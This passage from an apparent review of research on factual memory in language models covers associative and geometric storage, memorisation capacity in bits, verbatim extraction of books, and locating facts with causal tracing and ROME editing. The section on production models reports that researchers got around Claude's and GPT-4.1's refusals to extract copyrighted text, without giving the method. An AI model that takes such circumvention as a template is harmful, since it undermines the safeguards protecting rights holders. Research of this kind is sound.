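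Some features are also subject to more noise than others. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* reports that the most important features are nearly perpendicular to one another, while less important ones overlap more. If stored facts behave the same way, a model should confuse obscure people with one another more often than it confuses famous people.

### Lookup tables and maps

The calculation above treats the vectors as arbitrary labels. Wang and Sato make the same assumption when they define associative memory, which keeps the mathematics manageable. But training can also change the embeddings. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) argue that training often arranges the embeddings more like a map.

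They consider a network that memorises a graph, meaning a set of items (nodes) with links between some of them. Write Φ(u) for the embedding of item u. In associative memory, the score for v as the next token after u is, in its simplest form,

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

The embeddings are arbitrary and nearly perpendicular, and W is the sum of the outer products for all the links. The score is high only if training included a link between u and v. In geometric memory, the simplest form is

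score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ Φ(v)

Associations can also be stored in the embeddings themselves, without a separate table. The embeddings encode the structure of the whole graph, and the score for two items reflects how close they are in that graph, even if they never appeared together in training.

Take a path of four nodes, a–b–c–d, whose three links are the only training data. If the embeddings are perpendicular, W amounts to this table, in which 1 marks a link:

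| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The entries for a–c and a–d are both 0, so a single lookup can't show whether c or d is nearer to a. Finding out would take a chain of lookups, from a to b and then from b to c.

A map of the same path comes from a matrix called the graph Laplacian, L = D − A. A is the table above, and D is a diagonal matrix that holds each node's number of links (1, 2, 2, 1). An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers, one per node, that L only rescales. The first eigenvector gives every node the same number and is no use for telling them apart. The next one is

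(0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65)

These numbers place a, b, c and d in order along a line. Among all lists whose entries add up to zero and whose squared entries add up to 1, this one has the smallest sum of squared differences between linked nodes, so it places them as close together as those two conditions allow.

If each node's embedding is its number on this line, a scores 0.65 × 0.27 = 0.18 with b, −0.18 with c, and −0.42 with d. The scores fall with distance, although no training example contained both a and c. The map is less exact than the table because a scores highest with itself (0.42), and b scores higher with itself (0.07) than with its neighbour c (−0.07). Noroozizadeh and colleagues find that networks usually learn an extra component that suppresses these self-matches.

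### The path-star experiment

To test whether networks form such maps for graphs with many more than four nodes, Noroozizadeh and colleagues used path-star graphs, in which many separate arms of equal length extend from a central root. Each node is a token with an arbitrary name, so a network cannot tell from the name which arm the node is on.

Each model was a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch on one fixed graph. Some training examples were single links, which together covered the whole graph in both directions. Others gave the model a leaf (the node at the end of an arm) and required the full path from the root to that leaf. The path examples covered 75 per cent of the arms. The test used the leaves of the remaining arms, whose links the model had seen only one at a time.

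The first step away from the root is the hard one, because the model has to choose among thousands of arms. After that, each arm offers only one way forward. With a lookup table, the model would have to trace the path back from the leaf to the root, one node at a time, before writing the first step. Training rewards a nearly correct chain no more than a completely wrong one, so learning the chain should become exponentially harder as the arms get longer.

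The graphs had 5,000 arms with a path length of 5, or 10,000 arms with a path length of 6 or 10. Accuracy on the unseen leaves reached 100 per cent in the best case and was far above chance (1 in 5,000 or 1 in 10,000) in the others. The models still succeeded when trained only on the first step of each path, which removed any help from the later steps. Mamba, a sequence model without attention, also succeeded. By contrast, when the researchers put a new graph in the prompt each time, transformers did no better than chance even on graphs with two arms.

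The models appear to have done this by comparing embeddings. A leaf's embedding was more similar to that of the first node on its own arm than to those of the first nodes on other arms. The model could therefore choose the root's neighbour whose embedding was closest to the leaf's, which takes one comparison instead of a chain of lookups. When the researchers froze the embeddings so that training could not arrange them, the transformer failed even after 50,000 passes through the data. They call this preliminary evidence, since a different training method might still teach a network to chain its lookups.

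Reverse links were essential on the large graphs. Models trained only on links pointing away from the root failed to produce paths in either direction. Models trained only on links pointing towards the root could sometimes produce the path from leaf to root, which follows those links, but not the path from root to leaf. This may be related to the reversal curse, in which a model trained on a fact in one direction fails to recall it in the other. On graphs of around 15 nodes, links in one direction were enough for a map to form, so leaving out the other direction may have hurt retrieval more than storage.

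### Why a map forms

A lookup table would fit the links just as well as a map, so the researchers tested several reasons why training might produce the map. One possible reason is that training on the path examples favors it. But each arm's leaf and first node also had similar embeddings in models trained only on single links. After further training on the first steps, such a model reached high accuracy on unseen paths, although the accuracy soon fell.

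Lack of room for a table does not explain the map either. On small graphs, including a 4 × 4 grid and a ring of 15 nodes, freezing the embeddings forced the same networks to store the links in the middle matrix, and they could still fit every link. When the embeddings were free to change, the networks formed a map, even without weight decay or dropout (a method that switches off random parts of the network during training).

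The map is also no easier to find than the lookup table. With wide layers and a high learning rate, gradient descent built the lookup table in two steps but took 100 or more to build the map.

A last possibility, that the map forms because it is a shorter description of the data than a table, does not fit all the results. A table needs about log₂ n bits for each link among n nodes. For the ring of 15 nodes, a table that stores each link in one direction needs 15 × log₂ 15, or about 59 bits, while a two-dimensional map needs about 2 × 15 × log₂ 7.5, or 87 bits. Storing both directions would double the table's size and make the map shorter, but maps also formed when the training data contained only one direction.

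These tests rule out simple versions of each explanation, but the details of training can still matter. On the ring, a network that started with large random embeddings and trained at a low learning rate stored the links purely associatively. Raising the learning rate or adding weight decay made its storage more map-like. Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that a subtler pressure, such as training tending to find flat regions of the loss, may still explain the result.

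They have a partial explanation from a simpler network that contains only the embeddings, so the score has to be a dot product and an ordinary lookup table is impossible. If the rows of E are the embeddings, each training step changes E by

ΔE = ηCE, where C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ

D⁻¹A holds the true probability of each neighbour, and P holds the network's predictions, so C measures the remaining error. C can never be zero, because the network always gives some probability to repeating the same node, but training can still stop if CE is zero. On small graphs, E gradually lost its components along most eigenvectors. It kept only a few that vary smoothly across the graph, like the one that put a, b, c and d in order, and C stopped having any effect along those few. For the ring, E kept two of the 100 available directions, enough to lay the nodes out in a circle.

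This tendency to keep the leading eigenvectors is called spectral bias. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers have it too, mixed with some associative storage, because their maps look like the simpler network's but messier. The simpler network has no way to form a table, so it can't be used to explain why a network that could form either would form a map.

### From symbols to facts

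So far, the evidence for these maps comes from small models on symbolic tasks, where every item was a single token and all links were of one kind. In ordinary text, names span several tokens and the same relation appears in many wordings. Other researchers have had mixed results when asking pretrained models questions that combine two stored facts, such as the calling code of Frida Kahlo's birthplace. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also consider the associative view sufficient for facts that are not connected to one another.

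Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on random pairings of subjects with attributes under several relations. After training, each subject's embedding held a sum of its attributes' vectors, and the MLP layer selected the attribute that matched the relation. For example, Dante's embedding would combine the vectors for "Florence" and "poet", and the words "was born in" would lead the MLP layer to select "Florence".

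They then froze the MLP layer and gave the subjects new embeddings built for new pairings. The model answered correctly without further training. The MLP layer therefore could not have been storing the original facts as key-value pairs, even though its arithmetic still had the form f(xKᵀ)V. This is a reason to be careful about interpreting larger models as associative memories, although a one-layer model trained on random facts cannot show how often the same thing happens in them.

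### Precision, editing and false associations

The two forms of storage should produce different kinds of error. A lookup table should be precise as long as the noise from superposition stays low, because linked and unlinked pairs have clearly different scores. A map only approximates the links, so a true neighbour may score only slightly higher than an item two steps away.

Editing should also be easier with a table. An editor can replace one association by subtracting its outer product and adding another, which leaves the other pairs unchanged if their keys are perpendicular to the edited pair's key. In a map, a new link can move every item. Joining a and d in the four-node example turns the path into a ring, and the best arrangement becomes a square with a and c at opposite corners. The item furthest from a is now c instead of d, although the new link did not involve c.

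Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) tested for this kind of damage in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*. They trained models on entities arranged in rings, with relations such as "the next one clockwise", and then used editing methods to change a chosen fact in the weights. They left some relations out of both the edit and the set of facts that the method is meant to protect, so any change in those relations was a side effect. Noroozizadeh and colleagues interpret the results as showing that editing became difficult when a model had memorised these rings, and they suspect that geometric storage is the reason.

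Tables and maps should also produce different false associations. Interference in a table with random keys will produce arbitrary mistakes, while a map will tend to link items that share neighbours. That tendency also lets a model infer connections that no training text states, so useful and false inferences may have the same source.

In real models, the pattern of mistakes may not show which form of storage the model uses. Related words often have similar embeddings, so a lookup table that uses those embeddings as keys will also confuse related items. Either form could have produced the misplaced uses of "vermilion" that Sun and colleagues found. Telling them apart would take an intervention like the one Ravfogel and colleagues used. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say it is still unclear how to do this in a network with many layers.

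## How much the weights hold and what can be read out word for word

A network has a fixed number of weights, so there must be a limit to how much it can store, whether as tables or as maps. Researchers measure this limit in bits, which lets them compare it with the amount of training data.

### Measuring memory in bits

A compression program can use a language model's predictions to encode text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and a token with probability 1/2,048 takes 11. The better the model predicts a text, the shorter the code, so the code will be shorter if training has stored something about the text.

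But a model can predict a text well without having stored it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and then states the 31-digit answer. A model that can do arithmetic would predict those digits anyway. Morris and colleagues therefore define unintended memorisation as what a trained model holds about a particular text x beyond what a good general model would predict:

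M(x) = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂)

Here θ is a reference model that approximates the source of the data, and θ̂ is the trained model. H is the length of the shortest description of x given the models listed after the bar. Nobody can compute that length exactly, so the researchers use code lengths instead. The first term becomes −log₂ of the probability the reference model gives x, and the second becomes −log₂ of the higher of the two models' probabilities. If a sentence takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model and 30 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 70 bits of it.

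This is narrower than parametric memory. A reference model trained on a lot of text would also assign a high probability to "Florence" after "Dante was born in", so the formula would count almost none of that fact as memorised, even though it is in the weights.

On ordinary text, the estimate of how much a model has memorized depends on the choice of reference model. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A model that hasn't seen a string can't encode it in fewer than 11 bits per token on average, or 704 bits in total, and training on other strings doesn't help because they contain no information about it. If a trained model can encode a string in fewer bits, the reduction must come from having stored information about that string.

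They trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights for a million steps each, on larger and larger sets of strings. The models memorised small sets completely. On larger sets, the total number of stored bits rose and then levelled off, and they took the highest total as the model's capacity. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of weights, at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights, for example, stored about 25 million bits, enough for 35,700 strings. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision did not increase storage. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the best way to use the weights.

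### Why the estimates differ

In a 2024 paper on knowledge capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li had estimated that models store about 2 bits per parameter. Their models learned invented facts instead of random strings, which probably explains part of the difference. Every token of a random string counts towards the total, and the model only has to reproduce the string in one form. A fact comes inside a sentence, so the weights also have to store the language around it, and they have to link the fact to a name, not just to one wording.

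The amount of training matters too. The 6.86-million-weight model would have seen each string about 57,000 times if its training set were just large enough to fill it. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained all the weights of a smaller model on random strings and measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. Morris and colleagues mention the gap between their estimate and the earlier one only in passing, and these explanations still need a direct test.

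Tan and colleagues mainly studied how much a LoRA correction can store. On the same small model, with 2.2 million weights, corrections to all the main matrices stored 3.40 bits per trainable parameter at rank 16 and 2.39 at rank 1. The rank-16 correction had 197,000 parameters, so it held about 670,000 bits, or 84 kilobytes. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a rank-1 correction reached 2.53 bits per parameter, and the figure was still rising when training stopped.

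Pretraining did not increase the capacity to store random strings. Tan and colleagues attached the rank-16 correction to a frozen network with random weights, and at first it stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. The random network's scores were too small to give any token a probability above about 2 per cent. When the researchers also trained a single number that multiplied all the scores, storage rose to 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than on the pretrained network.

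What a model stores in practice also depends on the training method. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in the answers of some training examples. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on the answers themselves, the model stored 92 per cent of the information in two-digit secrets and 60 per cent of that in eight-digit ones. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, it stored none, because it had to produce a secret to be rewarded for it and almost never did so by chance.

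*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports a much lower figure, about 0.785 bits per parameter, for two-layer transformers that learned random labels, so 3.6 bits is not a constant for all transformers. Each example was a pair of numbers with one arbitrary label, and only the label counted as stored information. The same numbers recur in many pairs, so the model has to respond to the combination rather than to either number alone. That may make the task harder than continuing a random string, but the architecture and training also differed, so the comparison can't identify the cause of the lower figure.

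Song and Ye also measured how many passes through a dataset a model needs to memorise it. Over the range they tested, the number was about 12e^(11.1f), where f is the size of the dataset as a fraction of the model's capacity. A dataset that fills a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes, and one that fills half takes about 3,100. The formula was fitted to small models, but it suggests that ordinary training, which shows most text only a few times, will leave a model well short of its capacity.

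### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If storage grows with the number of weights, how much a model knows should indicate its size, even when its developer keeps that size secret. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions that a model cannot answer by reasoning, such as when a little-known institution was founded, and grouped them into seven levels of obscurity. He tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, and found that accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of size. A closed model's size can then be estimated from its accuracy.

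The estimates are rough. When Li left out each model of known size in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of two of the actual size. The 90 per cent interval runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. Refusals lower a model's score, so the method gives only a lower bound for models that often refuse.

The estimates depend on the calibration, not on a figure for bits per parameter. A founding year contains about 9 bits, so 1,400 such answers would fit in about 3,500 weights at 3.6 bits each. The questions are useful only as a sample of what else the model has stored. If a closed model was trained on far more text about obscure institutions than the 93 known models were, the method would overestimate its size.

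Two of Li's other results support the link between weights and facts. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, the total number of weights predicted accuracy better than the number in use. Newer models did not answer significantly more of the questions than older models of the same size, even though small models have become much better at reasoning.

### What fits in eight billion weights

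Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

That capacity is about 0.002 bits for each of the 15 trillion training tokens. If a good reference model needs 2 bits to encode a token of ordinary text, the whole capacity could store 14.4 billion tokens word for word, or about 0.1 per cent of the training data, with no room left for grammar, facts or anything else. Most of the training text therefore cannot be in the weights verbatim.

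This calculation applies a figure measured on models with at most 20 million weights to one 400 times larger. There is some evidence that capacity keeps growing in the same way, at least up to 1.5 billion weights. Morris and colleagues used their capacity figure to predict how well membership inference would work, which means judging from a model's loss on a text whether the text was in its training data. For three training sets, they predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The scores measured on a 1.5-billion-weight model were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96.

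In some of their smaller models, membership inference scored 0.97 although the researchers could not extract any passages. A text can therefore leave a measurable trace without being stored well enough to reproduce. The fitted curve predicts that membership inference will do no better than guessing on a typical text when a model has 100 or more training tokens per weight, and the 8-billion-weight model has almost 1,900.

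### Testing for a stored passage

We can't infer from the average of 0.002 bits whether a particular passage is stored. The usual test, called discoverable extraction, is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and check whether it reproduces the next 50 exactly. The model picks the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding), so the result is either a success or a failure.

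A single uncertain token can make word-for-word recall fail. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *How LoRA Remembers?* that greedy decoding always picks the right token if its probability is above 0.5, because no other token can then be more probable. Below that, greedy decoding may pick a wrong token, which then becomes part of the context for every later token. When they stored long texts with LoRA, they often found that the model reproduced almost none of the text even though its average loss was close to zero.

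Probabilistic extraction avoids the yes-or-no result by computing the probability that the model will produce the exact continuation:

p = p(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × p(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × p(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

The probability that a model generates a passage word for word is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a passage of 50 tokens, that is only about 0.5 per cent even if every token has a probability of 90 per cent. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) count a passage as extracted if this product is at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average of about 87 per cent per token. Ordinary text almost never reaches that average unless the model has stored it.

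The two tests can give different results. A follow-up paper, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), describes a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 13B reproduces exactly about one time in seven. Greedy decoding produces a slightly different version, so the passage fails the discoverable test. Requiring exact wording also misses passages that a model reproduces with a few small changes. From OLMo 2 32B, the team could extract 1.42 per cent of Wikipedia passages exactly and 2.57 per cent when they allowed such changes.

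### Books in open-weight models

In their 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of almost 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. They chose 100 books at random and the rest by hand, including popular titles and books by authors who were suing Meta. They moved a 100-token window along each book ten characters at a time and calculated how much of the book was inside at least one extractable continuation.

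Most models had stored very little of most books, with some striking exceptions. The table shows the share of two books that the researchers could extract with a probability of at least 1 per cent and of at least 50 per cent.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 1% | The same book, 50% | *Sandman Slim*, 1% | The same book, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
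| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B had also stored essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*, but the researchers could extract only about 0.6 per cent of a random sample of passages from Books3. A model can therefore have a low average extraction rate and still have stored whole books.

These results measure short passages, and the prompts came from the book. In a longer test, the team gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, using beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the best. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The only other help it got was a chapter heading whenever it stopped at the end of a chapter.

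This is compatible with the capacity limit. The book has roughly 80,000 words, or about 105,000 tokens. At 2 bits per token, storing it would take 210,000 bits, less than a millionth of what 70 billion weights could hold at 3.6 bits each. A model can store many whole books as long as they are a tiny part of its training data.

Failing to extract a passage is weaker evidence about what a model has memorised than succeeding. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, but nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts. They treat their figures as lower bounds and warn against generalising from 200 books to the whole collection.

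### Books in production models

Commercial chatbots are harder to test, because outsiders cannot see the probabilities and the systems may refuse to reproduce copyrighted text. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four models in August and September 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, all since superseded. They gave each model the opening words of a book and, if the reply was close enough to the original, kept asking it to continue. They had to get around refusals in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in the other two.

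The researchers counted only matching passages of at least 100 words, in the right order and with at most small differences. They recovered 95.8 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude, 76.8 per cent from Gemini, 70.3 per cent from Grok and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. From Claude, they also recovered over 94 per cent of each of three other books, including *1984*. But most of their attempts on copyrighted books produced 10 per cent or less, although they had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised. As a check, they tried a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue even its opening.

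These percentages do not rank the models by how much text they had stored, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. They say that the results describe only those runs. GPT-4.1's score is low partly because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. A refusal hides stored text but does not remove it, and even passages that a model seems to have forgotten can remain in its weights.

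A model can also retain a book's content without its wording. Given the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote a scene with the right characters and much the same events, but no stretch of it was close enough to the original to count as extracted text.

### Repetition and model size

Models are more likely to store passages that appear many times in their training data. The seven largest models Cooper and colleagues tested had all memorised the same two regions of *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations that appear all over the internet. Phi 4, whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce only a few parts of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, such as quotations from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. These passages must have come from other sources. Repetition would also explain why the most thoroughly memorised books are often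 popular.

This evidence is observational, because nobody varied the number of copies of these books and retrained the models. But it fits the experiments of Chang and colleagues, in which a model's gains from invented passages built up if it was trained on them again before the gains had faded.

Larger models usually store more. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of the Coates book, and the 8-billion-weight version much less. One reason may be that the same data take up a smaller fraction of a larger model's capacity, which made memorisation faster in Song and Ye's experiments. But models of similar size can differ widely. Cooper and colleagues could extract 49.1 per cent of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B but only 5.8 per cent from Qwen 2.5 72B. Newer Llama models also tended to store more than older ones of similar size. The training data or the number of passes through it could explain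 these differences.

### Remembered or guessed

A model can produce a passage from its training data without having stored it. Given a list that counts from 1 to 20, for example, a model can continue with 21 whether or not it has seen that list before. Morris and colleagues trained models on 64-token passages of web text, with all duplicates removed, and prompted them with the first 32 tokens. With very small training sets, they could extract every passage. As the sets grew, the success rate fell until it was almost the same as for passages the models had never seen. At that point, general language ability could explain all the apparent extraction.

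In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier looked inside Pythia models for the difference between guessed and recalled passages. They studied passages that the models could complete exactly from the first 32 tokens. They labelled a passage as guessed if it followed a repeating or counting pattern, or if its second half overlapped heavily with its first, and labelled the rest as recalled. One guessed passage was a series of nearly identical lines of drawing code that appeared only twice in the training data, while one recalled passage came from a news article with 783 copies.

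Dentan and colleagues then trained image-recognition networks to classify passages as guessed, recalled or not memorised, using the model's attention patterns. The networks scored at least 89.0 per cent on every category, compared with 64.7 per cent on the worst category of an older four-way classification. The older scheme had a separate category for passages that a model seemed to have memorised after only a few copies. Dentan and colleagues argue that this kind of memory is largely an illusion, because the passages are either guessable or have near-copies elsewhere in the data.

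The networks used for this classification may have learned to recognise repetitive text, which would not show that the model retrieves such text differently. Repetitive text produces diagonal stripes in the attention patterns, and the researchers defined guessing partly by repetition. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that every extracted passage was stored.

Guessing cannot explain how the models reproduce books. Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on novels published after the Llama models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no continuation had a probability close to their threshold of 0.1 per cent. In one novel, the highest probability among about 62,000 passages was roughly 10⁻¹⁴ per cent. General language ability can still help a model reproduce a stored book, because the weights need to store little or nothing extra for words that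 any good model would predict.

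## Where in the network a given memory lies

A model that has stored Dante's birthplace must hold it in some of its weights. Researchers have looked for such memories in single units, whole layers and directions within weight matrices. Each search method tests only some of the four criteria for a memory trace: specificity, reactivation, sufficiency and necessity.

### Knowledge neurons

The simplest possibility is that a few MLP units, or neurons, store each fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) looked for such units in BERT and called them knowledge neurons. They used gradients to estimate how much each unit contributed to the right answer, then tested whether suppressing the highest-scoring units weakened the model's expression of the fact and whether amplifying them strengthened it. Suppression tests whether the units are necessary for expressing the fact. Because the model already has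 the fact, amplifying the units is closer to reactivating a memory than to testing whether they are sufficient for it.

Dai and colleagues also changed facts by editing the weights that belong to these units. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried this on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. After editing, the model preferred the intended false answer to the true one in 28.7 per cent of cases, compared with 22.2 per cent before. Editing a few units should have little effect if a layer's units rarely work alone, as Geva and colleagues found, though the test may also be unfair to a method designed for BERT.

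### Causal tracing on one fact

Meng and colleagues looked for important layers and token positions instead. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model several times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

In the clean run, a program runs the model normally and saves all its activations. "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923 in an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

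In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise only to the embeddings of the tokens in "The Space Needle". The model still has enough information to predict a city, but it has lost most of the information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.

The third run starts with the same noise, but the program restores the clean run's activation at one token position and one layer. The model then calculates everything after that point as usual. If the probability of "Seattle" rises to 0.5, for example, that single activation contained enough information to recover much of the answer. The activation's indirect effect is the increase in probability over the corrupted run, here 0.499. Repeating the third run for every position and layer maps where the information is.

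Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise reduced GPT-2 XL's probability for the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points at layer 15. Restoring it in the last layers at the end of the prompt also worked, which is less surprising because the model is about to produce the answer there. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

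To test the role of the MLP layers, Meng and colleagues restored an activation but held the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring activations in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring those in higher layers worked about as well as before. The model therefore seems to turn the subject's name into information about the subject in the MLP layers in between.

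Causal tracing mainly tests reactivation, because restoring part of an internal state brings back the answer. Holding the MLP outputs at their corrupted values also tests whether their computation is necessary. Neither experiment changes any weights, so the memory trace could be in an earlier layer than the activation that contains the answer. Causal tracing also has coarse resolution, because researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once to get a clear effect.

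### Rank-one editing

To test the weights, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as a table of keys and values. Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris. The key k is the vector that enters this matrix at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random openings. The value v is an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris". An optimiser finds it, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". ROME then sets

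new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Like the training update of a linear layer, this edit adds an outer product of an error and an input. The edited layer returns exactly v for the input k. The matrix C measures how strongly ordinary text uses each input direction, and C⁻¹ makes the change smaller in the heavily used directions. For example, suppose k = (1, 1) and ordinary text uses the first direction four times as heavily as the second. Without C, the edit would add half of the error to the layer's output for each of the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). With C, it adds 0.2 of the error for the first and 0.8 for the second.

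The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on false statements of this kind. The neighbours are similar subjects that share the original answer, such as other landmarks in Seattle.

| Method | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it in paraphrases | Neighbours keep the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
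| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME's results are good evidence that changing one layer is enough to store a fact, because adding a single outer product to one matrix gave the model a "fact" it had not learned, in more than one wording. The neighbour scores test whether the change was specific to that fact. But because the experiment implants a new memory, it shows only that the layer can hold such a fact. The original fact may have been stored elsewhere, and the weights that produced "Seattle" may still be there.

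### What else an edit changes

An edit can affect more than the sentence it targets. After Meng and colleagues used ROME to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model generated text that credited him with the first vaccine and named the surgeon Joseph Lister as his collaborator. Some change in his biography is reasonable, but these details are fictitious. ROME did not change how the model described the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, but two other editing methods made the model describe him as a medical scientist too.

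An edit leaves other implications unchanged. ROME stores a fact in one direction, so after an edit to the Space Needle's location, the model can still output "Space Needle" when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark, and changing that answer takes a second edit.

Researchers can miss the side effects of an edit if they test the wrong facts. On a benchmark that checks an unrelated fact after each edit, GPT-2 XL scored 24.2 per cent before editing and between 23.2 and 24.9 per cent afterwards, whichever method Meng and colleagues used. The neighbour scores in the table vary far more, as one would expect if similar inputs interfere with each other.

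MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads its changes over several layers, can edit up to 10,000 facts, according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023). But choosing the right layer does not guarantee a clean edit. In the two-layer models of *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, causal tracing scored the first MLP layer higher, so the researchers made their edits there. Noroozizadeh and colleagues still interpret the results as showing that editing was difficult.

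### Does the traced layer matter?

If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, editing should work best at that layer. Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. ROME and MEMIT edit layers 4 to 9, but for many of the facts the tracing effect was strongest at other layers. ROME still achieved 99 per cent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and over 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. Facts with a stronger trace at layer 6 were slightly harder to edit there (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers the strength of the trace had almost no relationship to editing success.

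The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in ROME's success. Adding the tracing effect for each fact raised this to 94.8 per cent.

Hase and colleagues tried three editing methods besides ROME and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance in editing success on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Much of the variance remained unexplained, so tracing's small contribution doesn't seem to be due to ROME succeeding so often that there is little variation to explain. The tracing effect helped most consistently when they trained the model to give the right answer to a noisy prompt like the one that tracing uses.

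Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing is informative. In their view, it finds where information is present in the activations during a run, while editing finds where changing the weights can override that information. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. On average, their edits generalised best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, roughly where tracing effects were strongest. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing identified the right token, but their results count against using an individual fact's trace to choose which layer to edit.

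The two teams cite opposite findings about whether a transformer keeps working when its layers are reordered. Layers that interchangeable would be surprising, since each one depends on what earlier layers have added to the residual stream.

### The AI Engram estimator

Kwon and colleagues start from a trained network and calculate which part of each weight matrix a memory depends on. For one linear layer, let W₀ be the weights before training, W₁ the weights afterwards and ΔW the difference. The columns of X⁺ are the layer's inputs for the target content, such as pictures of cats, and those of X⁻ are its inputs for everything else. The component W⁺ should meet three conditions:

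- Sufficiency: (W₀ + W⁺)X⁺ ≈ W₁X⁺
- Necessity: (W₁ − W⁺)X⁺ ≈ W₀X⁺
- Specificity: W⁺X⁻ ≈ 0

Reactivation is part of the first condition. For a single linear layer, the first two conditions both rearrange to W⁺X⁺ ≈ ΔW X⁺, so sufficiency and necessity are the same requirement. In a whole network, one can hold without the other, so they still need separate experiments.

Minimising the squared errors gives

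W⁺ = ΔW Σ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

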